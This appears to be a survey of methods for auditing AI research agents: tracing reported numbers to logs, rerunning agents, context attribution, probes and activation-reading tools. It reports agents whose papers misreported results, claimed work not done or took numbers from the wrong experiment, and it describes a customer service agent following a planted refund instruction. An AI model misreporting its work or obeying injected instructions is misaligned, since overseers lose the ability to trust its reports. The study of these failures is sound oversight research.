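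GPT-6 Astra graded all 135 submissions four times. One set of questions concerned integrity, including whether the numbers in the paper could be traced to the logs. The agents knew the integrity requirements in advance. A submission had to meet all of them to pass, and 21 did: 11 by GPT-6 Astra, 6 by GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 by Claude Opus 5.5. None of the 21 also met the requirements for completeness and scientific success.

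Of the 114 failed submissions, 90 had papers that did not match the code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Many had more than one of these problems. Only two presented hard-coded numbers as if the agent had computed them.

Lee and colleagues call the 114 submissions not honest, which is stronger than the evidence supports. A submission failed the check if it failed a single item, and some false claims may have come from mistakes the agent hadn't noticed. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that all the runs had finished, but based it on the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. The plan and the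 log together prove that the runs are missing, but they don't show whether the agent knew.

### Numbers from the wrong experiment

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined what kinds of error the same submissions contained. They first broke down the 540 gradings by item. Items about whether the paper matched the code failed 52% of the time, compared with 38% for items about tracing numbers and only 1% for items about numbers written directly into the code. In typical failures, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

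They then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or other numbers that did not report a result. Among the other 211, 158 matched the result that the paper described, 47 appeared in the agent's files only for something else, and 6 did not appear at all. So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 89%, existed somewhere in the files. After correcting for how they had drawn the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues put the share at 81%. These are some of their examples:

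| What the paper reported | Where the value appeared in the files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation from a different experiment |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The result of the baseline method |
| An error of 0.144 for a control | The result of another arm of the experiment |
| A multiplier of 1.57 for extra computing steps | A line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds |

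Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that failures in this benchmark typically come from attaching a real number to the wrong experiment rather than inventing one. This explanation fits the baseline result better than the last example, where the two numbers may agree by chance, since an agent is unlikely to have copied a multiplier from a timer.

Chance matches could be common. When the researchers altered the last digits of reported values and searched the files for the altered numbers, they found 88% of them. A number that an agent had made up would probably match something in the files too, and would then count as coming from the wrong source. Altered values lie close to real results, so they may match more often than invented ones would. Even so, the figure of four in five can't by itself show whether numbers were misattributed or invented. Individual cases where the source is a closely related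 result are stronger evidence of misattribution.

The test with altered numbers also rules out auditing a report by searching the agent's files for each number and accepting any match. This method would have accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers in the labelled samples.

### Tracing a number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that tries to find the particular result a paper describes. It first collects the entries in the agent's result files that round to the reported number, leaving out bulk data. It then compares the set of words around the number in the paper, *C*, with the set of words that identify each entry, *E*, such as its label and file path:

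score = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

The vertical bars mean the number of words in a set. The score is high when the entry's label shares many words with the passage in the paper and contains few unrelated ones.

Finally, the program repeats the search with ten decoys, which are false values close to the reported one. For 0.4583, they range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program certifies the reported number if its score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high. In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 bits matched the value 0.87487 under a label that contained the words "entropy" and "bits", so the program certified it. Another paper gave a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The highest-scoring match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify the result.

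Of the 85 labelled numbers that the program certified, 78 came from the result described in the paper. But the program certifies only about 23% of all reported results. In the two labelled samples, 57% and 72% of the results it did not certify were also traceable. Some were in sentences with several numbers, which made the right entry hard to identify. The program's failure to certify a number is therefore a reason for a person to check it, but isn't evidence that the number is false.

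Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the traceable numbers when given the same evidence as the human labellers. It also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the program accepted 7. The two methods work best together. Of 129 numbers that the researchers had not used to adjust any method, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the program on 99 submissions. It certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8–17% for each of the other seven agents. The figure for Astra comes from four papers. Claude Opus 5.5 did fairly well in the official grading, but the program certified only 14% of its numbers. One possible reason is that the official grading covers a few headline results in each paper, while the program checks every result it can extract.

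The official figure of 21 passes out of 135 reflects the choice of judge and the strict pass rule as well as the quality of the papers. GPT-6 Astra passed 6 of a sample of 30 submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 when it regraded them with the same questions. Both judges ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and the open-weight models) in the same order. Each judge graded some work by its own model, but the sample was too small to show whether this affected the results. Nobody asked human experts to resolve the disagreements, so it isn't clear which judge was more accurate.

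In the treatment example, a program like this could confirm that a response rate in the report came from experiment C, but it couldn't show whether C was sound or how much it counted towards the 80%.

### When the log supports the agent

Close inspection can also clear an agent of suspicion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 for model calls, plus money for computing. The original authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both, mainly for poor choices of data and experiments and for conclusions that went beyond the evidence.

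The researchers read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had saved. They found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent experiments to make a conclusion more attractive. Both agents started with more marketable claims, gave them up when tests failed, and provided code to reproduce every result. In five cases, a sub-agent invented or misreported a result, but the coordinating agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught the error each time.

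The same model failed the integrity check on all 15 of its submissions to *Into the Unknown*. The two findings are compatible, because Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception that made a result seem stronger, whereas the benchmark failed a paper for any of the mismatches on its list. An agent could honestly abandon its main claim and still report the wrong number of training runs. The scaffolds and instructions also differed, and two projects are too few to estimate how often agents misreport their work.

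Execution logs support some conclusions about an agent's reasons. In one run, the agent planned to report a positive result as its headline finding, ran a test that showed no effect, and then dropped the finding. The order of events makes the null result a likely reason for the change, and readers can infer this without access to the model's activations.

The logs were less helpful in explaining why the agents stuck with weak approaches after repeated bad reviews. The researchers disagreed about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an early commitment that the agents could not abandon. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that log analysis involves discretion, and that they may have noticed the failures they expected more readily than others. The logs prove that both agents could check their budgets at any time and left more than half of the money for model calls unspent.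 The researchers suspect that models misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learn from human data, but did not test this.

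## Re-running the agent to find what its conclusion depended on

A log covers only the run that took place. To find out whether experiment C mattered, someone can also run the agent again without C and see whether it still reports 80%. The model writes new text in the new run and may take a different path, whereas a replay keeps the recorded text fixed.

### Recomputing the activations

Anyone who has the model's weights and the tokens in its context can recompute the discarded activations, apart from small numerical differences. A replay starts with all the tokens already written, so the network can process many positions in parallel. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this often makes processing three to five times as fast.

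In the treatment example, a replay would recover the token probabilities at the point where the agent wrote "80", including the 20% chance of "70". A fresh run would sample that token again, and might write "75" and then justify that figure.

Karvonen and colleagues use replay to check whether a company that runs a model for its customers really uses the advertised model and settings. Most software chooses a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total:

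token = the *i* with the largest ℓᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the network's score for token *i*, *g*ᵢ is the noise, and the temperature *T* sets how much the noise matters. The random seed determines the noise, so a checker with the same seed can predict nearly every token. In their tests, over 98% of the predictions matched. An auditor with the seed could therefore also test whether a recorded text is what the model wrote.

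Activations alone can't show whether the agent wrote the recorded text. A company could write any text, run it through the model and save the activations, and a later replay would match them. If someone had edited the agent's chain of thought, a replay would produce genuine activations for sentences the agent never wrote.

### What a replay needs

| Requirement | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The exact weights | The company keeps them secret, changes them or withdraws the model |
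| Every token the model read at each step | The record lacks the system prompt, hidden reasoning or text that compaction removed |
| Tool results as the model received them | A website or database has changed since the run |
| The same software, hardware and number format | Small differences in arithmetic change the activations |
| The random seed, to reproduce the choice of tokens | Nobody saved it |

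Saved text isn't quite enough either, because the model may have written a word as two tokens that the software would now read as one, and the activations would then differ. *T1* (2026) describes a training system that avoids this by keeping the tokens the model produced.

Outsiders can rarely meet these requirements for a commercial model, although the company that runs it may be able to. Once the company withdraws the model, outsiders can't run it at all. Open weights help, but two companies that offer the same open model may not run it in the same way. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests of Kimi K2 in which some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version in how they called tools.

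### Arithmetic that depends on other users

Even with the same weights and tokens, a server may not produce the same numbers twice. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

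Thinking Machines Lab found that identical requests can get different answers mainly because the number of requests a server handles at once varies. The server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and it splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes, so the answer to one user's request can depend on how busy the server is. A common earlier explanation was that the parallel parts of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order.

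The lab gave Qwen3-235B the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The software always chose the most probable token instead of sampling at random, yet the model produced 80 different texts. They were all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the lab made the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, using the fixed order took 42 seconds instead of 26.

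LMSYS adopted the method for SGLang, a program for running language models, in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). According to *IsoMoE* (2026), SGLang's deterministic mode can reduce the text a server produces per second by up to 52%. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the slowdown by processing each prompt on its own and padding later batches to a fixed size. It guarantees identical results only if the hardware, software versions, number format and division of work among GPUs stay the same. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) removed the last condition by getting identical results from different numbers of GPUs.

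*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact reproduction is a "tractable engineering problem". That seems right for a laboratory that prepares before a run. But an auditor probably can't exactly reproduce a run that an agent did last year on a shared server, because nobody is likely to have recorded the batch sizes.

Rounding differences affect a replay less than the 80 different texts suggest. In a fresh run, one changed token alters everything the model reads afterwards, but a replay supplies the recorded token at every position, so a rounding difference can't change the text.

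### Models that choose between experts

Rounding differences can have larger effects in a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the router picks.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often this happens. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems, then ran the same tokens through the model again in a different program, used for training. About 10% of the routers' choices differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

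The model's output changed much less than this. The KL divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is 0 when they are identical, was about 0.0015 per token, compared with 0.0006 for a model without experts. When the researchers recorded the original choice of experts and imposed it on the second program, the figure fell to 0.00075. A replay in the original program would probably start with fewer differences. *Miles v0.1* (2026) notes that reusing recorded choices adds little overhead, but carrying them through long agent runs adds a lot.

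An auditor who recomputes the activations still has to interpret them. If the auditor instead changes the evidence and runs the agent again, they only have to compare the conclusions.

### Removing an experiment

Three hypothetical agents assess a treatment that was tested in experiments A, B and C. Agent 1 counts all three experiments. Agent 2 counts only A, leaving out B as a duplicate of A and C as faulty. Agent 3 ignores the experiments and relies on what it learned in training. All three agents report 80%. If an auditor removes some of the evidence and re-runs the agents, they should report the following figures.

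| Evidence removed | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| C | 94% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| A | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| A and B | 20% | 50% | 80% |

Agent 2 doesn't change its figure when the auditor removes A, because it then has no reason to leave out B. If the auditor removes only one experiment at a time, agent 2 looks just like agent 3, even though agent 2's 80% rests entirely on experimental evidence. To tell them apart, the auditor has to remove A and B together.

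Removing C also can't show whether agent 2 examined C and rejected it or overlooked it. The auditor could learn more by editing the record so that C's instrument appears sound. If agent 2 had rejected C because of the instrument, its figure should fall to 50%, while an agent that had overlooked C would stay at 80%.

### Why one run of each is not enough

A real agent may not report the same figure every time, even with the same evidence. The effect of C is therefore a difference between two probabilities:

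effect of C = P(conclusion with all the evidence) − P(conclusion without C)

The conclusion must be something an auditor can check in every report, such as "the report gives the treatment at least a 75% chance of working". The auditor runs the agent many times with C and many times without it, and estimates the probability of the conclusion in each case.

Comparing one run with C to one run without it can be badly misleading. Suppose again that the model has a 40% chance of writing "80", a 25% chance of "75" and a 20% chance of "70". Two runs with identical evidence would then give different figures more than 70% of the time, so a change from 80% to 75% after removing C would be very little evidence that C mattered.

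Twenty runs of each may also be too few. If the agent reaches its conclusion in 16 of 20 runs with C and 19 of 20 without it, the estimated effect of C is −15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −35 to +5. At the same rates with 100 runs of each, the interval would be about −24 to −6, and the auditor could be fairly confident that C made the conclusion less likely.

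Using the same random seeds for the runs with and without a change can remove some of the noise. *TRACER* (2026) saved an agent's state, then continued from it with and without one change to how much of a tool's output stayed in the context, using the same three seeds for both versions. Sharing seeds helps less once the two versions have written different text, because the same random numbers then apply to different choices.

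### Redrawing one step

An auditor can also have the agent repeat one of its decisions instead of changing the evidence. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) keeps everything before a chosen step, has the same model make that decision again, and then runs the agent to the end several times to measure how much the outcome depended on it.

His example is a customer service agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The log shows the refund at the third step, but the agent had already committed to it at the second.

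Redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, so looking up the order could seem important only because the agent then gets another chance to decide against the refund. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a new choice still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. In the treatment run, that might be the step where the agent excluded patients over 70 from experiment C.

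This rule doesn't work well when two steps cause a failure only in combination. For these cases, Shah uses the Shapley value, which averages the difference a step makes over all combinations of the other steps. He tested it on an artificial process with a known answer, in which the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The method gave these steps 0.44 and 0.45 of the effect and an irrelevant third step nearly nothing. This shows that the calculation works, but artificial processes with three steps provide little evidence of how well it would find the decisive step in a research project that lasts days.

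### Context attribution

Context attribution avoids most of the repeated runs by keeping the agent's statement fixed and measuring how its probability changes when a source disappears. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the basic leave-one-out score for source *i*:

*s*ᵢ = log *p*(*Y* | all sources) − log *p*(*Y* | all sources except *i*)

*Y* is the statement. If the model gives "80%" a probability of 0.4 with C and 0.1 without it, C's score is log 4, or about 1.4. The auditor can read both probabilities from the model, so they don't have to be estimated from hundreds of reports.

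*ContextCite* (2024) removes sources in random sets instead of one at a time. As *AttriBoT* (2024) describes it, the method does one forward pass for each set and records how the statement's probability changes. It then fits a linear equation that predicts this change from which sources are present, and each source's weight is its score. The fitting procedure favours setting most weights to zero, so the method needs few passes when a statement depends on only a few sources. It is less suitable for a conclusion that depends a little on each of several hundred measurements.

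Later methods aim to reduce the computation required. *AttriBoT* reuses stored keys and values, works through sources hierarchically, and can use a smaller model in place of the original. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns to predict the effect of removing a source by using attention weights. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls are enough to approximate the leave-one-out scores of all sources at once.

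The score depends on which statement the auditor chooses. Without C, agent 1 would be less likely to write "80%" but more likely to write "the treatment works", so C's score is positive for the figure and negative for the verdict. The July 2026 method for separating sources from prior knowledge sets negative scores to zero. If an auditor applied it to the verdict, the method would label C as covered by the model's existing knowledge, although C was the only evidence against the treatment.

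In a long run, the agent may also have written about C in its notes. If the auditor deletes only the tool result, the notes may still contain "so about 80%", and the model may copy that figure, as the small Qwen models often did in Garcia's tests. To measure C's full influence, the auditor has to delete everything the agent wrote after reading C and let it continue from there, which again requires many fresh runs.

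### When two sources say the same thing

Agent 2's duplicate experiments illustrate a general weakness of leave-one-out tests. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers three agents that give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them loses no points, so a leave-one-out test gives each a score of zero. The Shapley value splits the points equally, giving each agent about 4.7.

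In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) worry about the opposite mistake, treating repetition as independent support. In their example, someone asks A, B and C the way to a café. A and B say to turn left, C says to take the second right, and the asker turns left. They argue that an explanation should mainly credit A, because B added nothing new. But their method scores each source only by the information the others don't supply, and they prove that two exact duplicates both score zero. A zero means that the source was replaceable, but the agent may still have used it.

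Testing every combination of sources solves the problem when there are few sources. Three experiments have eight combinations, including all and none, but 30 sources have more than a billion, so an auditor can test only a sample.

### Watson and explanations written afterwards

Some researchers have tried to recover an explanation in words as well as a list of influential sources. *Watson* (Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for agents that answer without writing out their reasoning. A second copy of the model receives the agent's prompt and answer and writes reasoning that could connect them. If the model can't fill in the gap between a prompt and an answer this way, the copy reasons from the prompt alone, and the software discards any attempt that ends in a different answer.

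The software then masks parts of the prompt one at a time to find which ones influenced the original model's answer. Another language model rejects explanations that neglect the influential parts or dwell on the others. Finally, a summary combines the points that the remaining explanations share.

Masking provides evidence about the agent, but an explanation that fits this evidence may still be false. The check may also reject a true explanation. For example, agent 2's answer doesn't change when the software masks all of experiment C, so an explanation that discusses C's faulty instrument could seem to focus on something unimportant.

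Rombaut and colleagues mainly tested whether the explanations were useful by using them to write hints for coding agents that had to locate a bug. One agent found the right place in 75 of 103 cases, compared with 71 when the hints came from its answer alone. Another found it in 34 of 57 cases, compared with 33. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Rombaut and colleagues also compared Watson's explanations with Qwen3-8B's own written reasoning. On 307 of 374 questions, the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, and a judge model rated the two explanations equivalent on 212 of these. They suggest that Watson may be closer to the truth where the explanations differ. The comparison can't show this, because the two explanations come from separate runs and nobody knows the model's true reasons in either run.

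### Inverting a step of the reasoning

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) changed the agent's reasoning and left the evidence alone. Khanzadeh inverted the first reasoning step of a GPT-4o-based agent, let the agent continue, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate the similarity *S* of the new and old answers from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score is 1 − *S*. Khanzadeh counts it as a violation if the answer stays nearly the same after a large change to the reasoning.

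| Kind of question | Average faithfulness | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics and logic | 0.329 | 20% |

Khanzadeh concludes that much of the written reasoning about facts is "Reasoning Theater". But he also reports that agents often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to their original answer. In one case, the changed step denied that humans cause global warming, and the final answer was almost the same as before. If an agent corrects a false statement inserted into its reasoning, its later reasoning may well have determined the answer. The unchanged answer shows only that the agent could reach it without the original first step.

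The percentages are also uncertain. The paper describes 500 queries but later refers to an audit of 30 pieces of reasoning. The rates in the table can't all come from 30 cases, since a rate of 96% requires at least 23 cases and a rate of 92% requires at least 12 more, which makes 35.

In the treatment example, inverting the remark that C had few patients would be a weak test, because the agent could still read the number of patients in C's results and correct the remark.

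### Scrubbing the evidence behind a claim

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit of reasoning steps. Software replaces the contents of the passages a step cites with the word "REDACTED" but keeps the labels and layout. A verifier then judges again whether the step is correct.

Suppose the verifier gives the remark "C had few patients" a probability *p* of 95% when it can read C, and *p*₀ of 20% when it can't. The audit expresses the difference as an amount of information:

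*D* = *p* log₂(*p*/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₀))

The result here is about 1.9 bits. If the verifier had assigned the remark a 90% probability without C, the result would be 0.02 bits, and the citation would add almost nothing.

The audit tests whether C supports the remark, which is useful for checking a report. But the verifier may use C differently from the agent, so the audit doesn't show whether the agent relied on C. To test that, the auditor would have to remove C from the agent's own context and run the agent again.

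Karim and colleagues acknowledge that the placeholder isn't neutral, because it signals to the model that someone has withheld evidence. They find this usually makes the verifier less likely to accept the step. They suggest also trying deletion and masks of the same length, and relying on a result only if it holds for all of them.

Deletion has its own side effects, since it moves the remaining evidence closer to the question. In one test, Qwen2.5-3B failed all 400 times to recall a value from far back in a long prompt, but succeeded 399 times when the prompt repeated the value near the question. Removing a long report on C might therefore change how well an agent uses A and B. The edited context may also contradict itself, for instance if the agent's plan mentions three experiments and only two remain.

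### Cost and the original run

Re-running a whole research project is expensive. Comparing 100 runs with C and 100 without it would cost $200,000 even at $1,000 a run, a third of what Kirgis and colleagues allowed each of their agents for model calls. A long project may contain hundreds of results worth testing.

Restarting the agent just before it writes its report would be much cheaper. This would show C's influence on the final judgement but not on which experiments the agent chose next. Predicting a change's effect is another way to save money. In *TRACER*, a trained model correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 84% of cases, but the effects were on the run's later cost, not its scientific conclusion.

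Experiments in the real world are harder to repeat. Recorded tool results cover only the calls the original agent made. If the agent orders a different blood test when C is missing, someone has to carry out that test or simulate its result. Shah uses simulated tools instead of real ones with side effects.

Even an auditor who could pay for unlimited reruns would mainly learn how likely the agent is to reach a conclusion. Suppose it recommends the treatment in 90% of runs with experiment A and 60% without it. A makes the recommendation more likely, but only between 33% and 44% of the runs that recommended the treatment with A would not have done so without it, and these rates don't show whether the original run was one of them. A recorded seed might help, because the auditor could use the same random numbers after removing A from the context. But after the first token that differs, those numbers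 no longer apply to the same choices.

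## Reading the reasoning from the model's activations

Re-running an agent shows how likely it is to reach a conclusion, but activations can provide evidence about the original run. Suppose an auditor has all the activations from that run, because the developer saved them or a replay recovered them exactly. They are unlabelled numbers, with one vector per layer for every token. The auditor still needs a method for turning them into statements about the agent's reasoning, and a way to check whether those statements are true.

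### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text or the model from an activation. To build one that detects unreliable experiments, an auditor could collect several thousand descriptions of experiments, half of them with a known flaw, and run the model over them. At one layer, the auditor would save the vector *h* at the end of each description, and then fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

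probability of a flaw = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

is close to 1 for flawed experiments and close to 0 for sound ones. If the probe also works on descriptions it wasn't trained on, the auditor could apply it to the activation at the end of C's results and might get a figure of 90%.

Probes take little compute, and a probe this simple can't do much reasoning of its own. But the auditor has to decide beforehand what to look for, and needs examples with known answers. In this case the auditor wants to know whether the model treated an experiment as flawed, but nobody has labels for that, only for whether the experiment is flawed.

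The model may also never calculate the quantity that the auditor expects. Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, trained three small transformers on an arithmetic task with four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each between 0 and 15. The task has natural intermediate steps:

*z*₂ = (*a* + *b* + *c*) mod 16, *z*₃ = (5*z*₂ + *d*) mod 16, answer = *z*₃ mod 8,

where "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. The models saw only the correct answers in training, not the intermediate values, and all three learned to solve the task perfectly. Belay then trained probes on one of the models, at 20 combinations of layer and token position, to find *z*₂. The best probe was right 23.8% of the time, where guessing would give about 6%. A probe for the remainder of *z*₂ after division by 8 reached 45.5%, where guessing would give 12.5%. Neither met the standard that Belay had set in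 advance.

Belay calls this a bounded negative result because the model may store *z*₂ at other positions or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The model may also not need *z*₂. The answer equals (5*a* + 5*b* + 5*c* + *d*) mod 8, so a network can combine the four numbers in any order and always be right. An auditor who probes for "the weight given to experiment C" likewise assumes that the model calculates such a weight.

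The model's activation for a word can also change over a long run. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave the model QwQ-32B puzzles about stacking blocks, with the usual names of the actions replaced by unrelated words, such as "attack" for "pick up". The researchers made 15 sets of replacement names and compared the model's activations for the same action under different names. These activations grew more alike until about 7,000 tokens into the reasoning, out of the 15,000 to 20,000 the model typically needed to solve a puzzle. By then, the activation for "attack" had come to reflect the word's role in the puzzle. An auditor who trained a probe on activations from the start of a run could therefore misread the same word later.

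### Information the model has and information it uses

Even an accurate probe only shows that the activations contain a piece of information. If the text states that C had 31 patients, a probe can probably recover that from the activations, along with the language of the text and the name of the hospital. Most of this information has no effect on the agent's estimate.

To find out whether the model used a piece of information, a researcher has to change it in the activations and see whether the output changes. In this procedure, called an intervention, the researcher pauses the forward pass at some layer, changes the part of the vector that seems to represent "few patients", and runs the remaining layers. If the probability of "80" changes, the model was using that part of the vector. Unlike deleting C from the context, an intervention can leave the recorded text and all earlier activations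 unchanged.

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested their finding by taking the activation vectors for each action from late in successful runs and mixing them into the activations early in new puzzles, at a ratio of one part late vector to two parts original. Accuracy rose by up to about 10 percentage points for some sets of names, though the average gain was smaller. Vectors averaged over all the sets of names helped most, which suggests they carried the abstract meaning of the action.

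The experiment also shows why an intervention needs a control. Adding random vectors in the early layers raised accuracy too, probably because they weakened the misleading everyday meaning of words like "attack". The meaningful vectors had a clear advantage only from about layer 20 onward. Without the random vectors, the researchers could have mistaken a general effect of disturbing the network for evidence about what it represents.

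### The J-space

Researchers have to choose what to look for before they use a probe, whereas the Jacobian lens produces a list of words for any activation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it does.

The method starts by measuring how a small change to the activation at layer ℓ would change the network's final vector, both at the same position and at later ones. The researchers average this over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives one matrix for each layer:

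*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*, for all positions *t*′ at or after *t*.

The method reads an activation by multiplying it by *J*_ℓ and converting the result into word scores the same way the network converts its final vector. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. The J-space is the set of vectors formed by adding a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

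Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". On 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In these cases, the researchers recovered a reasoning step that the model had not written down and confirmed that the answer depended on it.

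They also compared the lens with probes on 90 questions of this kind. They split each probe's vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, which carried 85–90% of the variation. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases, while swapping the remainder did so in only 28%. The second figure fell to 6% when they stopped the remainder from influencing the J-space in later layers. So most of what a probe picks up may have little to do with how the model reaches its answer.

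Without an intervention, the lens has the same limitation as a probe. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage with different tasks and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space each time.

| Task | Does the lens show "Spanish"? | Result after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Yes | "French" |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Yes | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
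| Continue the passage | Yes | Fluent Spanish, as before |
| Detect a French sentence in the passage | Yes | Still detects it |

The word was visible in all four tasks, but changing it affected only the first two. The pattern was similar across eight passages.

A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, which requires some record of how many characters each line contains. But numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked for the count or for something that depended on it, such as the first letter of the number.

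According to Anthropic, when researchers blocked Claude's J-space, it still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". Weighing three experiments against each other seems more like the reasoning that needs the J-space than like continuing a sentence, so it is reasonable to look for it with the lens. But each word direction stands for a single token. The lens might show "unreliable" while the model reads C, but no single token stands for a judgement such as "C counts for about a third as much as A". An auditor would also have to intervene to find out whether "unreliable" had any effect on the 80%.

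### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in whole sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds one from two copies of the model being studied. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from that description alone.

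Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor and trains the reconstructor to reduce its error. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

A score of 0 means the description is no better than the mean, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the rebuilt vectors miss 30% of the variation, which could easily include a small adjustment for the size of experiment C.

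This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. They are readable mainly because of how the training starts. Claude Opus 4.5 read texts and wrote what it imagined a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, and the verbalizer first learned to imitate these examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

They also found that the descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but a claim about the model's reasoning, such as "discounting the third experiment because of its size",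 can't be checked this way.

Researchers can partly check a description by editing it and seeing whether the model's output changes. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to use "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, but it showed that the description had picked up something that influenced a later word.

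### Do the descriptions show unwritten reasoning?

The descriptions would be most useful to an auditor if they revealed reasoning that a model does within a single forward pass. Researchers tested this with publicly available autoencoders for three open-weight models, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the models about 900 mathematics competition problems from US middle schools and Hungarian high schools and made them answer without writing any steps. Claude Opus 4.7 then graded whether the description of the activation just before the answer contained a method, intermediate values or a line of reasoning that led to the model's answer.

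Qwen's descriptions were of little use. Gemma and Llama each solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems, and the graders found the following in their descriptions:

| | Gemma: some hint of the reasoning | Gemma: resembles a chain of thought | Llama: some hint of the reasoning | Llama: resembles a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a correct answer | 76% | 16% | 60% | 16% |
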